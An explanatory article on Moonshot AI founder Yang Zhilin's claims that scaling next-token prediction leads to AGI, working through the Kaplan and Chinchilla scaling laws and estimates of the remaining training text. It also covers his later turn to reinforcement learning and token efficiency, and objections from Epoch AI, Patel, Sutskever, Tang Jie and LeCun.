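# Yang Zhilin on scaling laws and the limits of training data

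## Scaling laws and why training text might run out

Yang Zhilin is a Chinese computer scientist and the founder of Moonshot AI, the Beijing company that makes the Kimi AI models. In interviews in 2024, he argued that training models at ever larger scale to predict the next piece of text is the only principle that has worked in artificial intelligence. He also argued that this principle leads to artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people do. Sceptics answer that human text is running out, that predicting text is not understanding it, or that "scaling" now means too many things to count as one principle.

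Yang, born in 1992 in the southern city of Shantou, studied computer science at Tsinghua University and received his doctorate from Carnegie Mellon University in 2019. As a student he co-wrote two papers that are still well known among language-model researchers. Transformer-XL introduced a model design that could handle longer stretches of text. XLNet introduced an alternative way of training language models, and it beat Google's BERT model on 20 language tasks, according to InternetUA's *Китайський ШІ-тигр. Хто такий Ян Чжилінь* (2026). Yang co-founded Moonshot AI in March 2023, so he has a commercial interest in these methods as well as research experience with them.

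The worry about text comes out of one short formula, which needs a few terms first.

### Tokens, parameters and loss

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words, parts of words or other small units. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, turned about 16 billion words of training text into 23 billion tokens, or roughly 1.4 tokens a word. In next-token prediction, the model takes in a run of text and assigns a probability to every token that might follow. The training program then slightly adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers inside it, to raise the probability of the token that did follow. Nobody has to label the text, because it already contains the next token. Pre-training, the first and broadest stage of training, usually consists of repeating this process over trillions of tokens.

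The standard measure of error is the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct next token, averaged over text held back from training. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of 1 would have a loss of 0. One that typically gives it a probability of one in six has a loss of about 1.8.

Researchers count computation in FLOP, which are single arithmetic operations. To estimate the computation used in training, the field still uses a method from Kaplan and colleagues. Running a token through the model takes about one multiplication and one addition per parameter, and calculating how to adjust the parameters takes about four more operations, for a total of about six per parameter per token. Training a model with N parameters on D tokens therefore takes about C = 6ND operations. *Limite 1B* (2026), a technical report on a small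 language model, uses this estimate.

Many recent models, including Moonshot's Kimi K3, are mixtures of experts, which use only some of their parameters on each token. For these models, N must count only the active parameters. Kimi K3, released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters but activates 104 billion per token, according to *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026). Using the total in the formula would overstate the computation by a factor of about 27.

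### The formula and its floor

Kaplan and colleagues trained models of many sizes on datasets of many sizes and found that the loss falls along power laws, which means that each doubling of the input cuts the loss by a fixed percentage. Doubling the parameters lowered the loss by only about 5%. At that rate, according to the textbook *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026), halving the loss takes about ten thousand times as many parameters. The regularity of the curves impressed people. They held over many orders of magnitude, so a laboratory could train a few cheap models and predict how an expensive one would turn out.

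On text, the 2020 paper was reassuring. It advised spending extra computation mostly on bigger models, with data growing only as C^0.27, so that a hundred times the computation would need about 3.5 times the text. Two years later Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, overturned that advice. They trained over 400 models and traced much of the disagreement to a technical setting: Kaplan and colleagues had used one learning-rate schedule (the plan for shrinking the adjustments as training goes on) whatever the length of the run, which made shorter runs look worse than they needed to be. Hoffmann and colleagues then fitted this law:

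L(N, D) = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

L is the loss, and A, B, E, a and b are constants found by fitting the formula to real training runs. E is the error that even a perfect predictor would make, because several words could often come next. A/N^a is the error added because the model is too small to hold all the patterns in the text, and B/D^b is the error added because there is too little text to learn them from. These two terms shrink as N and D grow but never reach zero.

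If the amount of text D stays fixed while the model grows without limit, the middle term shrinks to zero and the other two don't change, so the loss can never fall below E + B/D^b. This limit is the "data wall" in formal terms. Each increase in model size lowers the loss by less than the one before, so the formula describes a slow flattening rather than the sudden stop that the phrase suggests.

Estimating the loss floor requires reliable constants, and the published ones were inaccurate. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered 240 of the original data points from the colours of a published chart, refitted the curve and found that the original fitting program had stopped too early. Their refitted constants are E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, B = 2085.43, a = 0.3478 and b = 0.3658.

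Gopher, a DeepMind model in the 2022 paper, had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens of text. With the refitted constants, its predicted loss is 2.000, and an infinitely large model trained on the same text would reach 1.949. Hoffmann and colleagues used about the same amount of computation to train Chinchilla, which had 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Its predicted loss is 1.974, so a model a quarter of Gopher's size achieved about half the reduction in loss that infinite size would have given. These small differences matter, since Chinchilla scored 67.6% on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, while Gopher scored 60.0%.

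The reason the loss follows such a curve is less settled. One plausible explanation starts from the long tail of language, in which a few patterns are very common and a great many are rare. Zou (2025), in *Can We Derive Scaling Law From First Principles?*, assumes that models master the common patterns first, and derives power laws for model size, data and computation from that assumption. Pan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding LLM Behaviors via Compression*, use information theory to arrive at a similar account, in which models learn grammar early and increasingly rare facts later. If this is right, the data term shrinks slowly because what a good model still has to learn is rare in the text.

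### How much text a given budget needs

For a fixed amount of computation, there is a best split between model size and text. Substituting N = C/(6D) into the law and minimising the loss gives the condition a·A/N^a = b·B/D^b, so the best D grows as C^(a/(a+b)). Because a and b are nearly equal, that exponent is close to one half. Chinchilla's rule of thumb, which the refitted law also supports, is about 20 tokens per parameter, or D = 20N.

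Combining the rule with C = 6ND gives C = 120N². A budget of 10^26 FLOP then calls for about 0.9 trillion parameters and 18 trillion tokens, and 10^28 FLOP calls for about 9 trillion parameters and 180 trillion tokens. A hundred times the computation needs ten times the text, because the model also grows tenfold. Hoffmann and colleagues' projections are close to this, with 21.2 trillion tokens for a model of 1 trillion parameters and 216.2 trillion for one of 10 trillion.

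The table adds two cases in which the text stays at 18 trillion tokens. The losses follow from Besiroglu and colleagues' constants.

| Computation (FLOP) | Parameters | Tokens of text | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 | 0.9 trillion | 18 trillion | 1.880 |
| 10^28 | 9 trillion | 180 trillion | 1.845 |
| 10^28 | 91 trillion | 18 trillion | 1.853 |
| unlimited | unlimited | 18 trillion | 1.847 |

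On these numbers, no amount of computation spent on 18 trillion tokens quite matches what 10^28 FLOP achieves with ten times the text. The third decimal deserves little trust, since the law is based on models of at most 16 billion parameters and its constants are uncertain, but the overall pattern is more reliable. A developer limited to 18 trillion tokens still gets about three quarters of the improvement it would get without that limit from the first hundredfold increase in computation, and about a third from the next. A shortage of text would therefore show up first as disappointing gains from very expensive models, well before progress stopped.

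### How researchers use and correct the law now

The rule of 20 tokens per parameter has held up. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, found that the published parameter counts were ambiguous by up to 15%, but that the ratio stayed near 20 under every interpretation. The ratio depends on the tokenizer. *Compute Optimal Tokenization* (2026) reports that the stable quantity is bytes of text per parameter, so a model whose tokenizer fits more text into each token needs fewer than 20 tokens per parameter.

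Developers mostly train on more text than the rule calls for, though. The rule minimises the cost of training and ignores the cost of running the model. A company that expects many users would rather train a small model for far longer than the rule recommends, because a small model is cheap to run. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) puts GPT-3, from 2020, at about 1.7 tokens per parameter and Meta's LLaMA-3 8B, from 2024, at about 1,875.

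Moonshot does this too. *Kimi K2* (2025), the company's report on the model before K3, gives 32 billion active parameters and 15.5 trillion training tokens, or about 3 × 10^24 FLOP. For that budget, the rule of thumb prescribes about 160 billion parameters and 3 trillion tokens, so Moonshot used about five times the prescribed amount of text. (The comparison is rough, since Hoffmann and colleagues fitted the rule to models that use all their parameters on every token.) Alibaba went further with Qwen3, which *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026) lists with 22 billion active parameters and 36 trillion tokens. Training it took about a twentieth of the 10^26 FLOP in the worked example but twice the text, so the example understates how fast developers go through text. *Kimi K2* cites the "increasingly limited availability of high-quality human data" as its reason for trying to learn more from each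 token.

The formula also assumes that model size and the amount of training text affect the loss independently, so it adds their effects. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026) tested that assumption in *Skaling* on two large sets of training runs and found it false, because raising N and D together lowers the loss by more than the sum of their separate effects. Their version raises the sum of the two terms to a power k, giving L = (A/N^a + B/D^b)^k + E. On their own runs, this reduced the average prediction error for models well beyond the fitted range from 5.2% to 0.7%. The old formula is least accurate when model size and text are far out of balance, as they would be for a developer short of text, which is another reason to treat the lower rows of the table as rough estimates.

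In the new formula, the loss still approaches a floor of E + (B/D^b)^k as N grows without limit. But it is less certain how much of the remaining error no amount of text could remove. On one set of runs the fitted E dropped almost to zero. Videau and colleagues do not take this as proof that the floor has gone, because none of their models was large enough to show the loss levelling off.

A more practical gap is that the 2022 law treats every token as new. A developer who runs short can train on the same text several times, but under the law the tenth reading is worth as much as the first. Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, measured what a repeated or paraphrased token is worth compared with a fresh one, using models of 14 million to 600 million parameters. The value falls with repetition until further repeats add nothing, and larger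 models reach that point sooner. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, found that past a certain number of passes the loss goes back up because the model starts to memorise its text, and that this effect is stronger in large models. Strong weight decay, a setting that pulls parameters towards zero and so discourages memorising, cut this penalty by about 70%.

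Better training methods can thus lower the floor. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) tested how far, using only 200 million tokens but setting no limit on computation. They tuned weight decay and averaged the predictions of several separately trained models. Ordinary methods would have needed 5.17 times as much text to match the resulting estimated floor. Their projections suggest that the advantage persists with larger datasets, although nobody has shown this at the scale of trillions of tokens.

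Kim and colleagues cite growth rates of about fourfold a year for pre-training computation and about 3% a year for the supply of web text. Under the square-root rule, fourfold computation means twice the text every year, so a one-time fivefold saving would cover only a little over two years of growth.

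## Yang's argument and how he revised it

Yang made his case most fully in an interview with the journalist Zhang Xiaojun, which Tencent News published on 29 February 2024. He traced his view to a long internship at Google, where at the end of 2018 he began working on language models built on the transformer, the design nearly all language models now use. Researchers had spent years trying to lower the error on datasets of only one or two million tokens, and some had invented very strange architectures to do it. Yang called this "woodcarving". It might improve the score on that dataset, but he thought it did not address what the field lacked.

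### A framework both general and scalable

Yang thought the field needed a first principle, by which he meant a framework that is both general (it can express any problem) and scalable (it keeps improving with more computation). In his view, anyone who has such a framework should mostly make it bigger, and a new algorithm is useful chiefly when it helps the framework scale.

Yang told Zhang that the only first principle that currently works in AI is scaling up next-token prediction. He credited OpenAI with betting on it when people in his circle thought the company was either mad or a fraud. In 2017 language models had a modest use, picking the most likely of several guesses made by a speech recogniser. Yang came to think that every problem comes down to estimating a probability, so a good enough estimator would be a general problem-solver. He conceded that text is only a limited projection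 of the world, but said the same method could model the rest with a wider range of tokens.

Eight days earlier, the Chinese publication Overseas Unicorn had run another long interview with him, available in English as ChinaTalk's *Moonshot AI's AGI Vision*, in which he applied his two conditions to other designs. He said that BERT, the Google model that his own XLNet had beaten, could have scaled but lacked generality, because it could not write an article at any size. He dismissed diffusion models, which produce images by gradually removing noise, for the same reason. He also admitted that the transformer meets both conditions only for the kinds of token it already handles, and that it still struggles to represent a large three-dimensional scene or all the files on a hard drive. So in early 2024 the evidence for his one principle came mostly from text, and he was predicting that it would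 hold elsewhere.

When Zhang asked how likely the scaling law was to turn out to be a dead end, Yang put the chance at "about 0". He was using "scaling law" broadly. He had told Overseas Unicorn that AI "is just a set of scaling laws", and he counted separate ones for pre-training, alignment (the later training that gets a model to follow instructions and behave as people want) and data from users. He expected scaling to fix hallucination, where models make things up, though perhaps by scaling something other than pre-training. Pre-training on human text is much more likely to fail alone than all these kinds of scaling are to fail together, so his "about 0" is weak evidence about whether text will run out.

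### Why prediction is compression

Overseas Unicorn asked Yang about the common doubt that a statistical model could ever lead to AGI. He replied in part that such a model learns what is certain in a chaotic world. He described this as lossless compression, which means storing data in fewer bits from which a program can restore the original exactly. The link between prediction and compression is a mathematical fact, even if one disputes the conclusions he draws from it.

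A token to which the model assigns probability p takes −log2(p) bits to store. In Yang's own example, someone asks a model for the capital of China, and it assigns 99% to the character 北, the first in the Chinese name of Beijing. Storing that character takes about 0.014 bits. A token to which the model assigns only 1% takes 6.6 bits. A text therefore takes very little space to store if the model assigns high probability to most of its tokens.

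The formula comes from a method that treats the numbers from 0 to 1 as a strip. The compressing program cuts the strip into slices, one for each possible next token, each as wide as the probability the model gives that token. It keeps the slice for the token that comes next, cuts that slice in the same way for the following token, and so on. At the end it stores a single number that lies in the last slice. If three tokens in a row had probabilities of 50%, 99% and 1%, the last slice would be 0.5 × 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.00495 wide. It takes about 7.7 bits to identify a slice that narrow, which is the sum of the bits needed for each token separately. (A real file needs a bit or two more for rounding.) A second program with the same model can repeat the cuts to recover the text exactly.

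The loss in the scaling laws is this same quantity in another unit, and dividing it by 0.693 converts it to bits. The predicted loss for a budget of 10^26 FLOP is 1.880, or 2.71 bits per token. With a hundred times the computation and ten times the text, the predicted loss is 1.845, or 2.66 bits per token, which is only about a twentieth of a bit lower.

Yang's examples illustrate E, the part of the loss that no model can remove. In an arithmetic sequence, the first two numbers determine all the others, so a perfect model needs no extra bits to store the rest. Most data also contains some noise. If a cup in a picture is equally likely to be red or green, its colour takes one bit to encode, however good the model is. A good model learns the shape of the cup and treats the colour as random. Similarly, Yang said, a language model can give nearly all its probability to one answer when naming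 a capital city, yet spread it over many possible words when writing a novel.

None of this proves that a model that compresses well also understands, and Yann LeCun, a well-known critic of this approach, denies that it does. The mathematics provides a measure of how well a model has learned from the text it has, but doesn't help with a shortage of text.

### Long context is "lossless" in another sense

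Moonshot's early slogan was "lossless long context", which Yang sometimes also called lossless compression, and this can cause confusion. Context is the input that a model can use while it answers. When Moonshot launched Kimi in October 2023, the assistant accepted 200,000 Chinese characters at once. By "lossless" Yang meant that the model uses such an input faithfully, so it can recover a detail from deep inside a long document and reason about it. One of his examples was a user who asks Kimi to screen fifty CVs. Even a model that predicts ordinary text very well can lose track of some of the CVs.

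He defended long context mainly on two grounds, the first of which was generality. He compared context to a computer's memory, which has grown by several orders of magnitude over the decades, and argued that a model with enough context could take in raw files directly. He saw similar growth in the history of the field. By his count, word2vec, a method from about 2013, used a context of about 5 words. Later designs reached 20 and then several dozen, transformers reached several thousand, and by early 2024 models could handle hundreds of thousands. He said that with a context of a billion tokens, today's problems would no longer be problems. Kimi K3 accepts a million tokens, according to Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing-Based Enterprise Releases World's Largest Open-Source LLM*.

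Yang's other reason was personalisation. He expected fine-tuning (further training for a particular use) to disappear in the long run. Instead, the model would have a user's whole history with it in its context and adapt to that person by reading it.

A longer context affects the shortage of text only indirectly, because it doesn't create any new text. Memorising a manual in pre-training matters less if the model can read it when someone needs it. And if long inputs let developers feed in raw video without first splitting it into tokens, as Yang hoped, they could train on far more kinds of data.

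### What he said about running out of text in early 2024

Yang told Overseas Unicorn that scaling means enlarging several "production factors" together, including data. The best models at the time had used 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP, and he thought AGI would need at least another two to three orders of magnitude. If he meant computation, a model trained by the rule of 20 tokens per parameter would need 58 trillion to 580 trillion tokens. His plan therefore depended on finding other data, and he had several suggestions.

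Yang expected developers to run short of text in 2024, and thought that multimodal data (images, video and sound) would delay the problem by one or two years. But developers would first need an architecture that could keep absorbing such data. In the Tencent interview, he said that nobody yet knew how to combine video generation and language in one model.

Synthetic data, which a model produces itself, was the more ambitious suggestion. Yang said it was relatively easy to make for mathematics and code, probably because a program can check calculations and run code, so developers can discard the failures and train on the rest. For general problems he offered only "some directions worth exploring". Even so, he thought that by 2025 or 2026 most of a model's computation might go into data the model had generated, with perhaps ten times as much used to generate the data as to train on it. He thought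 this would also ease the energy problem, since developers can generate data at many sites.

Yang also believed that almost every successful internet product had come to rely on data from its users, and that AI would too. He pointed to the image generator Midjourney as an early example. But he admitted that for text, improving the underlying model still helped far more than user data did, and that each new generation of models made the old user data less useful.

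To describe where AI should go, Yang pictured a black box with two cables, one for power and one for data. He said the data cable can deliver only so much, so the next generation of AI "needs to unplug the data cable" and turn electricity alone into intelligence. A week later, he told Tencent News that he expected two milestones within two to three years: AI that keeps improving without human data, and a single model of the world that unifies text, images and video.

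Of these suggestions, only data that the model generates itself could replace data from outside. Video and user data still come from outside the model, so they only add to that supply. Yang claimed progress on self-generated data only for narrow problems.

### November 2024: reinforcement learning

Yang had reordered his priorities by 16 November 2024, when Moonshot presented k0-math, a model for mathematical reasoning, and he took questions from the press. According to KrASIA's *Scaling law remains valid, but priorities are shifting, says Moonshot AI founder*, he said that the main problem from the first transformers to GPT-4 was how to scale, and that data and algorithms posed no fundamental difficulty. Now, he said, more computation might no longer help directly, because good data was scarce. He thought pre-training had room for another half to one generation of models, and he expected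 the leading developers to use up that room in 2025.

He also estimated the supply, saying in KrASIA's English translation that more than twenty years of the internet have produced at most "tens of terabytes of tokens". He probably meant tens of trillions of tokens, since T is a common abbreviation for both terabyte and trillion, and trillions fits much better. At roughly four bytes a token, thirty terabytes would hold under 8 trillion tokens, about half of the 15.5 trillion that *Kimi K2* reports for the company's model of the following year. If he did mean tens of trillions, the limit he gave in November was below most of the range implied by his February plan.

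His remedy was reinforcement learning, in which a model trains on its own attempts at a task and is rewarded for those that succeed. Pre-training uses a fixed body of data, which Yang now called a rather crude approach. With reinforcement learning, people might label a hundred examples and the model would generate the rest of its training material by working through problems. The difficulty then shifts to checking whether the model's reasoning was right, which a person or a program has to do. Yang called this the core issue of the approach.

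Yang presented all this as another form of scaling, and he was right that progress still depends on computation. But in February his first principle had two parts, next-token prediction and scale, and in November he kept only scale as the main way forward. He said that reinforcement learning meant "changing the target function". A model trained this way still writes one token at a time, but it is rewarded for a correct answer, whether or not anyone has ever written those words. Reinforcement learning also does not clearly pass his own test from February. It scales, but it is general only if people can find a reliable reward for every kind of problem, and mathematics is about the easiest case.

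Yang also revised the role he gave multimodal data. In February, he described a model that unified text, images and video as one of the two big milestones that would follow long context. In November, he said the second step was mathematics and deep reasoning. He still considered vision necessary for interacting with the world, but said thinking set the upper limit of what AI could do.

The new view also suited his company, Moonshot. Yang doubted that anyone could keep raising pre-training budgets from $1 billion to $10 billion to $100 billion in successive years. Spending on reinforcement learning started much lower, so ideas would matter more than computing power for a long time, which he openly called an advantage for Moonshot. He may still be right, but his company's interest is a reason to look for independent evidence.

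### The data wall as "an objective fact"

After Moonshot released Kimi K2 in 2025, Yang gave another long interview, which The AI Corner's *Yang Zhilin's Agent Playbook* quotes in rough translation. In it he calls the data wall "an objective fact". By then he saw two ways around it. One was still reinforcement learning, and the other was token efficiency, or how much a model learns from each token of training data. Moonshot had switched to a different optimiser, the procedure that adjusts a model's parameters during training, and Yang said one piece of data was now worth two with the old optimiser. At that rate, a model would learn as much from thirty trillion good tokens as it would have from sixty trillion before.

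He may also have dropped the first answer he gave in February 2024, which was to use video as a source of training data for language. ThakiCloud's *Yang Zhilin’s Vision* reports him as saying that multimodal data does little for a model's ability with text. This is a vendor's summary, and its figure for K2's training tokens conflicts with Moonshot's own, so the remark needs better confirmation.

According to a column by TIMEWELL, Yang has said that token efficiency raises the ceiling of intelligence as well as saving money. The scaling law supports this claim. If each token counts double, the data term B/D^b becomes B/(2D)^b, which is about 22% smaller. For 18 trillion tokens, that lowers the minimum loss of an infinitely large model from 1.847 to 1.840. But the gain comes only once, and at recent rates of growth in computation it meets only one year's growth in the need for data, so Yang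 needs a series of such improvements.

The idea also fits his older argument about compression. Suppose a sender and a receiver start with the same untrained model and train it on each stretch of text as soon as they have exchanged it. The receiver never needs a copy of the finished model, so the length of the compressed file is the sum of the model's losses over the whole training run. A model that learns more from each token produces a shorter file, so by this measure it compresses better.

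### 2026: three things to scale

At a summit in Beijing on 10 January 2026, Yang named token efficiency and long context as the two directions that would lead to stronger agents, which are models that use tools to carry out tasks over many steps. In 2024 he had argued for long context by talking about memory and personal histories. His new argument was about loss. According to the summary in ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026*, he said that transformers beat the older LSTM networks mainly on long inputs, where their loss is much lower. This connects long context to the scaling laws more directly, because a model that makes good use of everything it has already read predicts the next token better, with no new text to train on.

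In March he added groups of agents to his argument. In a speech at a conference held by the chip company Nvidia, he said that Moonshot was looking for gains from scale in token efficiency, long context and "agent swarms" at once, and that the gains would multiply (李, 2026, *月之暗面Kimi杨植麟 GTC 2026 演讲*). In a swarm, one program divides a job among up to several hundred agents working in parallel. Yang compared this to building a company worth a hundred billion dollars, which might take one person a hundred years but takes several hundred clever people far less. Swarms use more computation on a task after training, so they need no extra human text, but they don't by themselves improve the underlying model.

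A week later, at the Zhongguancun Forum in Beijing, he described making large models as essentially turning more energy into intelligence. 李 (2026), in *2026中关村论坛*, also reports Yang's account of how research has changed. It first depended on internet text and human labels, then turned to large-scale reinforcement learning in 2025. Next, he said, AI would lead the research, inventing its own training tasks, defining its own rewards and trying out new architectures. This is very close to the box of February 2024 with only its power cable left. He still treated data as an input, though, since the first of the three methods he listed in that speech was to get more intelligence out of the limited data that already exists.

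## The sceptics' objections

Yang now concedes that human text is limited, so his dispute with the sceptics is partly about how much text is left and how much a future model would need. Some critics also doubt that a model trained to predict text understands anything, however much text it gets. Others complain that "scaling" is now used so loosely that nothing could prove him wrong.

### How much text there is

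The most detailed estimate comes from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI. In *Will we run out of data?*, Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2022) estimated how much public human text exists and when a single training run would use all of it. They revised their figures in 2024. They started from Google's index, which they put at about 250 billion web pages. An average page in Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, holds about 7,000 bytes of plain text, and a token is about four bytes. These figures imply a total of about 440 trillion tokens. Because each figure is uncertain, they also ran simulations over plausible values, which gave a median of 510 trillion.

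| Source | Tokens (or the equivalent in text) | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl | 130 trillion | 100 to 260 trillion |
| Web pages that search engines index | 510 trillion | 130 to 2,100 trillion |
| Whole web, including closed platforms | 3,100 trillion | 1,900 to 5,200 trillion |
| Images | 300 trillion | none given |
| Video | 1,350 trillion | none given |

Villalobos and colleagues think that only 10% to 40% of the indexed text is worth training on, even after deduplication. But a model can train on good text several times, which they estimate multiplies the supply by three to five. The two corrections roughly cancel out, leaving the equivalent of about 400 trillion tokens.

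The largest training sets had grown about 2.4-fold a year. Villalobos and colleagues combined that trend with a forecast of computing budgets and expected a single training run to use the whole supply of text in 2028, with a range of 2026 to 2032. Such a run would take about 5 × 10^28 FLOP. If developers keep exceeding the rule of 20 tokens per parameter, this could happen about a year sooner.

The trend held for at least one more year. Meta trained Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens in 2024, and Alibaba trained Qwen3 on 36 trillion in 2025, 2.4 times as many. Three more years at the same pace would take the largest training sets to about 500 trillion tokens in 2028. But Moonshot trained Kimi K2 in 2025 on less than half as much text as Qwen3, so a developer can build a competitive model without matching that growth.

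Finding more text would not change the date much. With demand growing 2.4-fold a year, doubling the supply would delay it by less than ten months. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that using private messages and closed social media would add about a year and a half, and would gravely violate users' privacy. They also considered paying people to write. Ten million people typing all day would produce about 70 trillion words a year, at a cost of hundreds of billions of dollars.

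The same arithmetic supports Yang's guess in early 2024 that images, video and sound would delay the shortage by one or two years. Adding all the images and video in the table to the indexed text roughly quadruples the supply, making it last another 1.6 years. This generously assumes that a token of video is as useful for training as a token of text.

If Yang did mean tens of trillions of tokens, his estimate of the supply is lower than Epoch AI's. Epoch's figures give 51 to 204 trillion tokens of usable text before any repetition (10% to 40% of 510 trillion). Yang may have had a stricter standard of quality in mind. If his estimate was right, Qwen3 had already used a large part of the supply.

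Villalobos and colleagues do not expect the shortage to stop progress, because they think developers will probably get around it with synthetic data, other kinds of data and methods that learn more from each token. Their forecast is therefore evidence that the old way of supplying training data will end around 2028, which Yang accepts, but it provides little evidence about what happens afterwards.

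### How much text a model would need

*Will scaling work?* (Patel, 2023) describes a much larger shortfall. Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on his podcast, wrote the essay as a debate between an invented sceptic and believer. The sceptic starts from an estimate that a model would need 10^35 FLOP of training to write a scientific paper as well as a person, and concludes that this would take about 100,000 times more text than the world has.

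The sceptic is right that training with 10^35 FLOP would take an enormous amount of text, about 580,000 trillion tokens under the rule of 20 tokens per parameter. But to get a 100,000-fold shortfall, the sceptic must have assumed a supply of only about 6 trillion tokens, less than half of what Meta used for Llama 3 a few months later. With Epoch AI's estimate of 400 trillion, the shortfall is about 1,400-fold.

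Even that figure matters only if somebody could pay for 10^35 FLOP. Patel's believer reckons that a model with 10,000 times GPT-4's computation would cost about 1% of the world's annual output. Epoch AI puts GPT-4 at roughly 5 × 10^25 FLOP, so the most anyone could afford would be around 5 × 10^29. Under the rule, a model trained with that much computation would need about 1,300 trillion tokens, some three times the supply. Better training methods might make up a threefold gap but could not make up a 1,400-fold one, so the sceptic's case depends on whether useful research takes 10^35 FLOP. It now seems that it doesn't, because models already write research papers and prove new theorems, and no training run has come anywhere near that size.

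The sceptic's better argument doesn't depend on that estimate. By his count, the models of 2023 had been trained on the equivalent of 20,000 years of human experience and still reasoned poorly. He thinks a learner that needs so much data is failing to generalise, and that 100,000 times more data would not fix this. The believer replies that most web text is useless for learning to reason, and that people start with a brain shaped by hundreds of millions of years of evolution.

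The comparison with people is still a problem for the view that text is all a model needs, but the sceptic's evidence of poor reasoning is now out of date. He cited SWE-bench, a test of fixing real software problems, on which GPT-4 scored 1.7% and Claude 2 4.8%. In January 2026 Yao Shunyu, a former OpenAI researcher now at Tencent, said that Claude could write 95% of the code for its own project, according to Geopolitechs' *A Coversation between China's Big Four in Foundation Models* (2026).

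Patel himself gave a 70% chance that scaling, together with better algorithms and hardware, would lead to AGI by 2040, and a 30% chance that the sceptic was right. He thought the outcome depended mostly on whether models could learn from data they had made themselves.

### The end of pre-training as people knew it

Ilya Sutskever is a harder critic for Yang to dismiss because he co-founded OpenAI, which Yang credits with betting early on this approach. In 2024 and 2025, Sutskever said that pre-training, as developers then practised it, would end.

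Li (2025), in *Historic Breakthroughs and Great Challenges in Intelligent Computing Technology*, quotes Sutskever as saying that usable new data is close to running out and that this will force the industry to change how it trains models. Sutskever had not given up on scale, but he thought researchers now had to work out what to scale, which is very close to what Yang said in November 2024.

Li Guojie, a senior computer scientist at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, was more doubtful. He wrote that the scaling law may have reached its ceiling, since pre-trained models were improving more slowly. He also expected the most valuable data, such as recordings of driving in extreme weather, to be rare and hard to collect. But he pointed out that people had announced the end of Moore's law (the steady growth in the number of transistors on a chip) for many years while chipmakers kept extending it.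 He thought models might also keep growing for several years, although any technology pushed in a single direction eventually comes to an end.

Tang Jie, chief scientist of the Chinese AI company Zhipu, questioned the cost of scaling at the January 2026 Beijing summit where Yang also spoke. He said that going from 10 terabytes of data to 30 or 100 still helps, but asked whether the improvement justifies spending one or two billion dollars. He called brute-force scaling "the dumbest way" to raise the upper limit of intelligence, and proposed that developers measure "intelligence efficiency", the gain per unit of resources.

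The scaling law gives a rough estimate of the gain from more data. With the constants from Besiroglu and colleagues, going from 10 terabytes (about 2.5 trillion tokens) to 100 terabytes lowers the predicted loss by about 0.035, and the next tenfold increase lowers it by only 0.015. The first gain is still larger than the predicted difference in loss between Gopher and Chinchilla, and Chinchilla scored almost eight points higher on MMLU. More data can therefore still make a noticeable difference, but each further step takes about ten times as much data and yields less than half the gain of the step before.

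A power law predicts diminishing returns of this kind, so Tang's remarks are consistent with the law, though they are a reason not to rely on it as a business plan. Yang would probably agree, since he spent his own talk that day on token efficiency.

### Whether a good compressor understands anything

Yann LeCun, who won the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, co-wrote a paper with Yang when Yang was a doctoral student. In February 2024, days after OpenAI showed its video generator Sora, LeCun wrote that trying to model the world by generating pixels was wasteful and "doomed to failure". He argued that generation works for text because text has a finite number of symbols, so a model can easily represent the uncertainty about the next one. He thought handling that uncertainty was intractable for video, because the next frames can vary continuously in a vast number of ways.

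Zhang Xiaojun raised this with Yang in the Tencent interview. Yang answered that a model that assigns probabilities to videos is doing lossless compression, as a language model does. If it compresses well enough, he said, it can explain everything in the world that can be explained. He also doubted that a model could compress videos well if it couldn't generate them.

Yang is right that the finite number of symbols doesn't settle the matter. A digital video also consists of a finite set of values, and a model can predict them piece by piece. LeCun's complaint about waste is harder to answer. Lossless compression rewards a model for every bit it saves, whether the bit concerns an oncoming car or the leaves moving behind it. Yang said that a good model treats noise as random, as with the colour of the cup, but the model still has to learn how leaves usually move to get the probabilities right.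 LeCun prefers a "world model" that predicts only what matters for acting.

Yang also distinguished video models, which he said compress the world itself, from text models, which compress human behaviour that has already passed through a brain. On that view, people have filtered out most of the noise by the time they write something down. This helps explain why text is so hard to replace, and why a lot of video may be a poor substitute for a little text.

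LeCun's broader objection was that language models cannot learn real knowledge of the world at all. Yang accepted that the problems LeCun described were real but thought he was exaggerating. He repeated that the same method would produce a general world model if it were given a wide enough range of tokens. That is a prediction about models nobody had yet built, so existing models provide better evidence.

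Patel's believer cites an experiment in which researchers trained a transformer only on lists of moves from the board game Othello. They could then work out the position of the pieces from the numbers inside the model, although nobody had given it the rules or shown it a board. Learning to predict moves had led it to keep track of the game. But Othello is far simpler than the real world, and its moves determine the position completely, while text leaves out most of what happens in the world.

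The sceptic in the same essay objects to the idea that compression is intelligence, arguing that Einstein was intelligent because he could come up with relativity, and that knowing the finished theory did not make him more so. Likewise, training does the compressing, and the model is only the result. This is a fair point about terminology, but it raises the practical question of whether models that compress better can also do more.

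In *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested this on 31 models from many organisations. They collected about 100 million characters each of web pages, computer code and mathematics papers, all recent enough that the models were unlikely to have seen them in training. They then compared the number of bits each model needed per character with its scores on 12 benchmarks. In each of the three areas, models that needed fewer bits scored higher, and the relationship was almost linear (a correlation of about −0.95).

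That is strong evidence that loss measures something useful. But the link was much weaker when the text did not match the task, for example between compression of computer code and scores on general knowledge. A model with more computation and better data will also usually do better at both compression and the tasks, so the correlation cannot show that compression produces the ability.

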